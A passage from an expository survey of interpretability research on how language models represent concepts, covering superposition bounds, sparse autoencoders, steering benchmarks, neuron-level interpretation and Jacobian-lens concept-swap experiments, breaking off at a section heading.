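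Garg and colleagues separate two properties that researchers often treat as one. Concepts are linearly represented if the activation is a weighted sum of their directions a₁ to aₘ, as in the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. They are linearly accessible if each concept i also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation is within a tolerance ε of the concept's weight in that sum. The table gives the number of dimensions needed for each property when at most k of m concepts are active, omitting constant factors that depend on ε.

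| What the concepts must be | Dimensions | Kind of bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly represented, with any method of reading | k log(m/k) | Enough |
| Linearly represented and linearly accessible | k² log m | Enough |
| Linearly represented and linearly accessible | (k² / log k) log(m/k) | Necessary |

The first row is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse data from few measurements. The other two rows are new. Under both properties, the number of concepts can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the number of dimensions needed for linear reading grows roughly with the square of k, the number of concepts active at once. A nonlinear method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activation needs only about k times a logarithmic factor.

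The proof of the lower bound uses the table of all dot products bᵢ · aⱼ. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each probe has to respond to its own concept. A table with diagonal entries close to 1 and tiny entries everywhere else must have a high rank, but the rank of this table is at most d. So if d is too small, every sufficiently large group of concepts contains a pair that interferes. A theorem about graphs then implies that some concept has interference from at least 2k others. At least k of these push its reading in the same direction, and activating k such concepts together makes the reading wrong by more than ε.

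Thresholds do not help much. The researchers proved nearly the same lower bound for concepts that are simply present or absent, even if each probe has its own threshold. The threshold in the three-concept example reduces the number of dimensions needed but cannot change how quickly that number grows.

These bounds are probably stricter than a language model needs, because they require correct readings for every possible combination of k concepts. If concepts have random directions in 4,096 dimensions and ten of them, chosen at random, are active, positive and negative interference mostly cancel, and a typical false reading is only about 0.05. The theorem also shows only that storing an exponential number of concepts is possible, not that trained models store anything close to that many. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer has a limited number of neurons to read them with.

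The directions of two concepts need not be orthogonal if each concept's probe vector is nearly orthogonal to the other's direction, as in the earlier example of truth and formal wording. The researchers constructed a case in which all the concept directions are nearly parallel but every concept is still readable, which requires long vectors. If all the vectors have length 1 and the readings are nearly exact, each concept's probe vector must almost coincide with its direction, and the directions of different concepts must be nearly orthogonal.

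### Finding the directions with a sparse autoencoder

A linear probe needs labeled examples of a concept that somebody has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for directions without labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs h from that list. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the two steps as follows, apart from notation:

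z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The entries of z are features. The function σ sets weak readings to zero; in one common version, a reading passes through unchanged if it reaches a learned threshold for that feature. Each feature also has a direction in W_dec, and the reconstruction ĥ is a sum of the active features' directions plus a constant. Training minimizes

|h − ĥ|² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in z)

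The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

If a model stores sparse concepts in superposition, an SAE is a reasonable way to look for them. But the features that minimize the loss may not be the concepts the model uses. Suppose that A and B in the three-concept example always occur together. A single feature with the direction (0.5, 0.87) then reconstructs the activation as accurately as separate features for A and B, and makes the second term half as large. The learned features can also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

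Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) made the method widely known by applying it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature was active for text and images about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held that feature at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge.

To hold a feature f at a value α, one replaces its entry in z, reconstructs the activation, and adds back whatever the original reconstruction had missed. Everything except the change to f cancels:

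h_new = h + (α − z_f) d_f

where d_f is the feature's direction in W_dec. The edit therefore adds a vector to the activation, as other steering methods do, and its only special ingredient is the direction. This makes it possible to test whether directions from an SAE are better than those from simpler methods.

SAEs also lose information. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model's next-token predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Adding back the missing part avoids this loss during steering, but the features still describe only some of what the model passes to later layers.

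### Do dictionary directions beat simpler ones?

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods for detecting a concept in text and for steering a model to write about it. They took 500 concepts for each test from the published labels of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and tested two layers of each model. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote texts that contained each concept. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained it. The detection test also included difficult negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

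For steering, a language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
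| Finetuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one direction from labeled examples and uses it both to detect a concept and to steer the model.

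SAEs did worse than the difference of means at both detection and steering, although the gap in steering was much smaller than prompting's lead over both. In direct comparisons on the same concept, the difference of means beat the SAE 58.7% of the time, counting ties as half. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Using labeled examples to choose a better SAE feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. This is further evidence that detecting a concept and changing it require different directions.

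A classifier that only counts words reached a detection score of 0.914, so most of these concepts can evidently be recognized from vocabulary alone. The detection scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods detect more abstract concepts. The steering scores may underrate SAEs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels for SAE features tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas, so some features may have failed because their labels were wrong.

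Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the benchmark had used the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to the input, while others mainly affect the output. One feature in an early layer was active on the word "primary", but strengthening it made the model repeat "school" over and over. Strengthening a feature in a later layer made the model write fluently about hair. To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers strengthened each feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much this raised the probability of the words associated with the feature's direction.

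Keeping only features that scored at least 0.1 on this test gave steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470 at the two layers of the larger Gemma model, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. The researchers describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. But their scores without the filter were already 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter raised them by a factor of only about 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at the other. The filter also removes concepts whose features don't work, whereas the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts. Still, the result shows that a test that takes little compute can predict which features will steer well. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) similarly found that selecting features by their effect on the model's output improved steering in three models.

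Jørgensen and Hansen replaced each feature's label with a tag from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They chose the tag that best matched the posts on which the feature was active. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA but still worse than prompting. Like the earlier reply, this study kept only the most promising features, so its results show what good SAE features can do rather than how a typical one performs.

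Two later studies suggest that the arrangement of feature directions in an SAE's dictionary affects steering. SAEs often split one concept across several features, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that using only the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Features whose directions were similar to a probe's direction often worked about as well. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that how closely other directions crowd around a feature partly predicts how strongly it must be pushed to steer the model, with a rank correlation of up to 0.55 in absolute value. In Qwen3-8B, crowding predicted only whether a feature could steer the model at all.

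These benchmarks measure whether a model can bring up a topic while staying fluent and following the instruction. Asking the model to bring up the topic still works best for this. None of the benchmarks tests whether steering makes answers more accurate.

### The case for single neurons

SAEs became popular largely because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron is a unit inside an MLP layer. When active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a model already comes with a large dictionary of directions. But many neurons appeared to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

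Superposition would explain why some neurons respond to several concepts (polysemanticity), but polysemanticity doesn't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the concepts' directions may also be orthogonal to each other but not aligned with the neurons. For example, if two concepts have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the space of two neurons, the first neuron responds to both, even though there are no more concepts than neurons.

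Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who helped find some of the early examples, now thinks that he and others misread them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he reported retraining InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence. He made standard improvements to its architecture but kept its size and training data the same. In the retrained model, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated concepts.

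According to Cammarata, much of what looks like an arbitrary mixture of concepts in a neuron arises because the neuron starts responding to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included.

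In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, two researchers working with Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. To interpret each neuron's vector, they used the J-lens, which relates directions in the middle of a model to the tokens they later make more likely. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

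One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases (the tool is John the Ripper). An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* observes that researchers use several tests of whether a unit has a single meaning, and that a unit can pass one and fail another. The "John" neuron fails a test based on its inputs but passes one based on its output.

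Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it. Because the J-lens describes directions in terms of tokens, it may miss contributions that do not correspond to any word.

Neurons also seem useful in practice. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers chose neurons without further training. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do.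 This finding removes one of the main arguments for training a separate dictionary.

The evidence is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image model, the directions in which activations vary most gave better explanations than neurons. Cammarata's results for InceptionV1 suggest that old architectures may partly explain this, but nobody has shown it for AlexNet.

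### How many neurons a prediction needs

If neurons are the natural units, researchers can measure sparsity directly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some groups of its neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, although comparing against random text made the task easier. The researchers agree that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

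*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the increase in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models that use all their neurons on every token.

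This matters for superposition because each active neuron adds its vector to the same residual stream, which has only a few thousand dimensions. No later layer could read 286,000 separate contributions from it. Many neurons must therefore add to the same concepts, or affect later layers mainly through their sum. Even when a neuron has a clear meaning, later layers may not be able to read that meaning separately from the stream.

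### Crowding in the residual stream

The superposition account claims that the residual stream holds more directions than it has dimensions, and that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. The work on neurons challenges only the second claim. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) accepts the first claim but rejects the second, arguing that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition in both would create too much interference.

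In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) mainly argue that even with a perfect list of features, one part of a model affects another through the residual stream, which represents more concepts than it has dimensions. They still describe neurons as polysemantic, but this argument does not depend on that. The strength of the direct connection between two parts is the dot product of the vector the first writes and the vector the second reads. In the three-concept example, a neuron that writes A has a connection of −0.5 to one that reads C, whether or not that connection is useful.

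Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Such connections rarely have an effect when the model processes ordinary text. But adding a concept's direction to an activation by hand can create combinations that never occurred in training, and the edit may have side effects that no probe would have predicted.

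## Changing a concept in the middle of a computation

A probe can show that a model has formed a concept without showing whether the model uses it. To test this, a researcher changes the concept in the activations partway through the layers and lets the remaining layers run. If those layers depend on the concept, the output should change to match. When Nanda and colleagues made such edits to the Othello model, its predicted moves changed accordingly.

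Almost any large change to an activation will affect the output, so testing an edit requires a specific prediction. If an edit turns "spider" into "ant", the model's answer to a question about the number of legs should change from eight to six. If the model answers "seven" or produces nonsense, the edit has probably just damaged the computation.

### Adding, removing and swapping

The simplest edit adds a multiple α of a concept direction v to the activation h:

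h_new = h + αv

Another edit removes the concept by subtracting the part of h that lies along v:

h_new = h − [(h · v) / (v · v)] v

Suppose the activation is (3, 0.5, 2), where the first axis represents "spider", the second "ant" and the third everything else. Adding 2.5 times the "ant" direction gives (3, 3, 2), in which both animals are strongly present. Removing "spider" from the original activation gives (0, 0.5, 2), in which neither animal is strongly present.

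To exchange the two animals, one puts their directions side by side as the columns of a matrix V. Its pseudoinverse V⁺ finds how much of each direction the activation contains, and a function σ exchanges the two amounts:

c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here c is (3, 0.5) and σ(c) is (0.5, 3), so the difference is (−2.5, 2.5). Adding it along the first two axes gives (0.5, 3, 2), with the third coordinate unchanged.

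In this example, ordinary dot products would also give c, because the two directions are orthogonal. If the "ant" direction were (0.6, 0.8, 0), its dot product with the activation would be 2.2, but most of that would come from its overlap with "spider". The pseudoinverse accounts for the overlap and gives 2.625 for "spider" and 0.625 for "ant". Exchanging these amounts gives (2.2, 2.1, 2). The pseudoinverse corrects only for overlap between the two swapped concepts, so if either direction overlaps with a third concept, the edit changes that concept too.

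When the two directions have the same length, a swap doesn't change the length of the activation. A researcher can make the swap stronger by multiplying V(σ(c) − c) by a constant. With orthogonal directions and a constant of 2, the activation becomes (−2, 5.5, 2), and its length rises from about 3.6 to about 6.2. A stronger swap is more likely to change the answer, but also more likely to produce an activation unlike any the model computes from ordinary text.

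### Steering with a pair of prompts

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that two short prompts can be enough to find a useful direction. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on a pair such as "Love" and "Hate" and subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer:

s = h("Love") − h("Hate")

The researcher then adds a multiple of s at the same layer while the model processes a new text. With this vector added, a model completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. The method needs no training or labeled data.

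The researchers tested a vector for weddings more systematically on GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. About 2% of the model's continuations contained wedding-related words without the vector, and more than 90% did when it was applied at the sixth layer, which worked best. The vector also improved the model's predictions of sentences about weddings in web text and hardly affected its predictions of other sentences. Vectors for other topics, except "art", made the model write about those topics more often.

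The difference between a model's activations on two prompts reflects everything that distinguishes the prompts, including irrelevant details such as spelling. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues reduced this problem in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by averaging the differences over many pairs of prompts.

These experiments show that a direction can change what a model writes about, but they are fairly weak evidence about how the model computes. The wedding vector may simply make wedding words more likely, as an edit to the final activation would. A more demanding test is to use a direction to change a concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer, and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

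### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues), which describes a method for finding such directions without labeled examples. The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at every layer, based on how activations at that layer affect the token's later score.

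The first step is to calculate the Jacobian, which here records how small changes to an activation at layer ℓ and position t affect the final activation at the same position or a later one, t′. The researchers averaged these matrices over all such positions in 1,000 ordinary texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

If someone adds a small vector δ at layer ℓ, the final activation changes by about J(ℓ)δ on average. Ignoring normalization, the score of a token y with unembedding vector u(y) then changes by

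u(y) · (J(ℓ)δ) = (J(ℓ)ᵀu(y)) · δ

The vector J(ℓ)ᵀu(y) is the J-lens vector for y at that layer. Its dot product with any small edit estimates how much the edit will raise the score of y, at this point in the text or later.

Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how that text uses the concept. The J-lens averages over unrelated texts, so it keeps only effects that recur across contexts. Hernandez and colleagues' maps instead average over examples of one relation. Replacing J(ℓ) with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, gives the logit lens.

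One can also use the same matrix to read an activation, by multiplying the activation by J(ℓ), applying the model's final normalization and unembedding vectors, and ranking the tokens by score. *J-Space* (2026), an independent article, tried this on the small open model Gemma 3 4B with the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, before the readings shifted to words such as "legs" and "claws". With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

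In Claude models, the readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and mainly show the next token in the last few. The unspoken concepts appear in between, so most of the edits apply to those layers.

### Swapping an unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To complete the sentence, the model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors at every position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

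They repeated the experiment with 50 questions of this kind, replacing each concept with a random one from the same category. The answer implied by the new concept became the model's top prediction for 54% of the questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens vectors succeeded less often in all three models. The correction for the later layers therefore finds directions that affect the computation more, even though both lenses start from the same unembedding vectors.

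The method also worked for concepts other than facts. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the J-lens showed "fight" as the planned rhyme for the next line, which the model ended with "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the edit also affected the word before the rhyme. In another case, the model was answering in Chinese, and swapping the English words "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed its answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the one for "long".

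The steps of a computation are easiest to see in arithmetic. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. The researchers also edited these values using differences of means, which do not depend on the J-lens. Editing the 21 worked about 71% of the way through the model, editing the 42 worked at about 79%, and editing the 49 worked only in the last few layers.

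In Sonnet 4.5, they replaced different steps with the same number:

| Swap | Answer the swap implies | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 42 becomes 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 becomes 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" becomes "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

Each swap made the implied answer the model's top prediction. The effect of inserting 63 therefore depended on which step it replaced, as expected if later layers use the new value in the rest of the calculation.

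### One concept in many questions

If a model stores "France" in a form that many parts of the network can use, one edit should work for many questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" while it processed texts about the country's capital, main language and continent. The same swap produced "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia".

The full experiment was less successful. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each category and 12 swaps for each kind. Only 76 of the 192 swaps made the expected answer the model's first choice. Doubling the strength raised the number to 101. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Of the 96 month and animal swaps, 34 succeeded, and months did better than animals.

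When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original answer, but the expected answer often appeared lower in the ranking. Swaps were more likely to succeed when the original concept's J-lens vector was strongly present before the edit. Swaps of animals and numbers may therefore have failed because the model represents these concepts along other directions, or because it answers questions about them without the kind of representation that the J-lens finds.

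The arithmetic results suggest that the effect of a swap also depends on where the number comes from. Swapping 21 or 42, which the model had calculated, changed its answer, but swapping 4 or 17, which it had read in the question, had almost no effect. The number words in the larger experiment also came from the text. This pattern spans two different experiments and was not tested directly, and the final 7 in the calculation was a partial exception. But it is a reason not to treat "the direction for 17" as the only place where a model stores the number.

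### Tasks that the swap does not affect

Some tasks do not depend on a concept's J-lens vector even when the vector is present. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, followed by different tasks. At the token positions of the question, they swapped the J-lens vector for the language's name with the vector for another language's name.

| Task | Before the swap | After Spanish becomes French |
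|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the readings about equally often for every kind of task, but only the answers to the first three kinds depended on it. A probe could not have distinguished those three from the others, because it would have detected the concept in all of them.

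In a related experiment, the model either continued a text with lines of fixed width or answered a question about the width. To continue the text, it has to track how many characters fit on a line, yet the J-lens showed almost no numbers during this task. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties inside the model did not change where the lines broke. When the model answered the question about width, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model can evidently keep the same information in more than one form and use a different form for each task.

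The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. The strongest version of this edit reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but it hardly affected tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a text or finding an answer in a passage. The edit affected math problems less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because it no longer had to hold every intermediate result in its activations.

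Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to a "global workspace", a term from a theory of how the brain makes a small part of its information widely available. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that whether a model uses a concept direction depends on the task as well as the concept.

### How a small part of a vector can have most of the effect

The J-lens vectors account for only a small share of what a model represents about a concept. Gurnee and colleagues took the activation just before the model's response to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the resulting concept vector with a sum of 16 J-lens vectors, which accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of its squared length.

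The researchers then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. They scaled both parts to the same size and edited the activations with each one separately. Swaps with the small part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps with the remainder.

Variance measures a vector's length along certain directions, but an edit along them has an effect only if later layers read them. Suppose a concept vector is (1, 3.8), and the part of the model that names the concept reads only the first coordinate. That coordinate accounts for about 6.5% of the squared length (1 / (1 + 3.8²)), but adding (1, 0) affects the name as much as adding the whole vector, and adding (0, 3.8) doesn't affect it.

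Later layers may also amplify some directions more than others. In the middle of the model, MLP layers responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random vectors of the same length. The rest of the representation, outside the J-lens part, still contains information that the model can use for other purposes. For example, a probe for tense still responded strongly to past-tense sentences after the researchers removed the probe's J-lens part, even though the word "past" ranked low in the J-lens readings.

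The J-lens method selects directions that affect the model's words, so it is not very surprising that these directions control what the model reports. Two-step questions are a better test because the concept being changed is not itself the answer. The researchers found directions for the unspoken concepts by averaging activations, then split each direction in the same way as before. Swapping the J-lens part, which contained 10% to 15% of the variance, produced the expected answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder.

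Some of that 28% might come from later layers using the remainder to write the concept back into the J-lens directions. When Gurnee and colleagues tested this by repeating the edit while holding the amounts of the relevant J-lens vectors at their original values, the success rate fell to 6%. So for these questions, most of the information about the concept lies outside the J-lens vectors, but nearly all of its measured effect on the answer passes through them.

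### Whether the swap also inserts the answer

The most obvious objection to the spider experiment is that the "spider" vector may overlap with the vector for "8", and the "ant" vector with the one for "6". Swapping the animals would then also partly swap the answers, so the model would not need to compute how many legs an ant has.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing the layers at which the two kinds of swap take effect. If the animal swap worked only because it contained some of the answer, it should work at the same layers as swapping "8" for "6" directly. In Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the unspoken concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer. This suggests the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

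A subtler version of the objection is that "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for French things. The model might add this direction to one for capital cities and get "Paris" without first identifying the country. In that case, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" would change the same direction and should work at similar layers, so the timing result also counts against this explanation. But when outside researchers fitted a J-lens to the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well for some questions. The control may therefore not hold for every question or model.

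In the arithmetic swaps, the vector for 63 led to 70 in one place and 133 in another. This result is harder to explain away, because a vector that contained part of an answer should favor the same answer wherever it was used.

An edit may also change a long response merely by making the model write or avoid a particular word, which then influences the rest of the text. Experiments that judge whole responses therefore call for caution. The spider question does not have this problem, because its answer is the next token and differs from both words in the swap.

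### Edits that create unusual activations

A successful edit can also mislead if it works through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Suppose every text about spiders has the activation (1, 0) and every text about ants has (−1, 0). The first coordinate distinguishes the animals, but no later layer uses it. A later layer responds to the second coordinate, but that coordinate is zero in all ordinary text.

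A researcher who edits along (1, 1) might replace the spider activation's component in that direction with the ant activation's component. The result is

(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1)

The second coordinate is no longer zero, so the later layer may now change the answer from eight to six. The edit combines a coordinate that contains information about the animal with one that affects the output. The result seems to show that the model uses the direction (1, 1), although neither coordinate normally connects the animal to the answer.

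Researchers call this a dormant pathway. The J-lens offers some protection against this problem because its directions are chosen by their effect on the output. In the example, the J-lens direction would be the second coordinate, and its reading for ordinary text would be zero. But in the actual experiment, the J-lens showed "spider" before any edit, and swaps worked best for concepts whose vectors were already strongly present. The experiment that held J-lens amounts at their original values also suggests that the effect goes through directions that vary in ordinary use. This evidence doesn't fully rule out dormant pathways, because a J-lens vector is an average over many texts and may contain parts that are inactive in any one of them.

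An edit can also push an activation outside its normal range. Even a swap at normal strength leaves most of the original concept in place. The edited activation then combines the J-lens part of "ant" with much of the rest of "spider", a combination that ordinary text may never produce.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the size of an edit could explain its effect. In one experiment, a sentence implied France without naming it, and the model had to name a country that the sentence did not describe. Removing the "France" vector in the earlier part of the middle layers made the model wrongly answer "France" about five times as often. An edit of the same size to another country's vector had a much smaller effect, so size alone doesn't explain the result. However, this kind of control cannot show that the edited activation is normal.

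### Concepts without a token, and the results for GPT-2

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, but many concepts take several tokens to name. For "photosynthesis", it can show only a fragment such as "phot". Its vectors are also averages of linear approximations, so they contain errors. These errors matter more for editing than for reading, because an edit writes them into the activation along with the concept.

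To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for about 12,700 common words from passages that lead up to each word without using it. They averaged the activations at the end of the passages, subtracted the average for all words, and multiplied the difference by the inverse covariance of the activations. Marks and Tegmark had used a similar correction for truth probes. With these vectors, swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Unlike J-lens swaps, these swaps did not become much less successful as words grew longer.

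Results from small models are less favorable. A separate outside test compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers examined in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. For GPT-2 small, neither fitting the J-lens on more text nor correcting for how common each token is reversed the result.

Next-token prediction is a poor test of whether the J-lens finds unspoken concepts. If a model represents "spider" in its middle layers before answering "8", a lens that shows "8" in those layers predicts the next token better but misses the intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues had themselves reported that the J-lens predicted Sonnet 4.5's next token less well than the logit lens through most of the network.

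In the same test, the J-lens was also worse at predicting the tokens up to five places ahead, which is closer to what it was designed to measure, and that reply does not cover this result. GPT-2 small and medium have only 124 million and 355 million parameters and may do little of the multistep reasoning that the method is meant to reveal. The test did not include swaps, so it does not show whether J-lens directions have the expected effects in GPT-2. It does show that success in large models is not enough reason to assume the method works in small ones.

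### Why similar directions have different effects

Two directions can appear to represent the same concept but have different effects when edited. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of preliminary notes, gives an example with two features for "green". The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network similar to a sparse autoencoder that approximates the computations of MLP layers. Both were active on similar texts and directly favored words for green.

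The researchers asked a model for the color of grass. Suppressing one of two features changed the answer from "green" to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature connects mainly to later features for hexadecimal color codes, used in programming. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

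To test whether such connections help predict the effect of an edit, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular question. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

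| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly favors | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

A ranking based only on the texts that activate a feature was barely better than chance. Information about later connections helped more than information about words, but even the best score was far from 0, and the sample was only ten groups. The result fits Arad and colleagues' distinction between features that respond to an input and features that affect the output. It also suggests that "the direction for green" is an incomplete description unless we also specify which later computations use it.

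## Whether concept directions can be added together and scaled

A successful edit to one concept doesn't show that edits to several concepts will combine. In July 2024, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out two tenets of the linear representation hypothesis that imply how they should. The first, composition as addition, is that a model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors. For example, an activation for feedback in an informal style would contain a vector for feedback plus one for informality. The second, intensity as scaling, is that a concept's vector is longer when the concept is more strongly present or the model is more confident about it. The "Monday" vector, for example, should be shorter when it is unclear whether a text refers to Monday. Olah allowed that concepts that are simply on or off might be an exception to this.

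The tenets about how a model represents text also imply predictions about edits. Adding two concept vectors should produce text with both concepts, and adding a longer vector should produce more of the same concept. At the last layer, the effects of edits on log-odds add and scale exactly, but an edit at an earlier layer passes through nonlinear steps, which can break both predictions.

### Vectors that break both tenets

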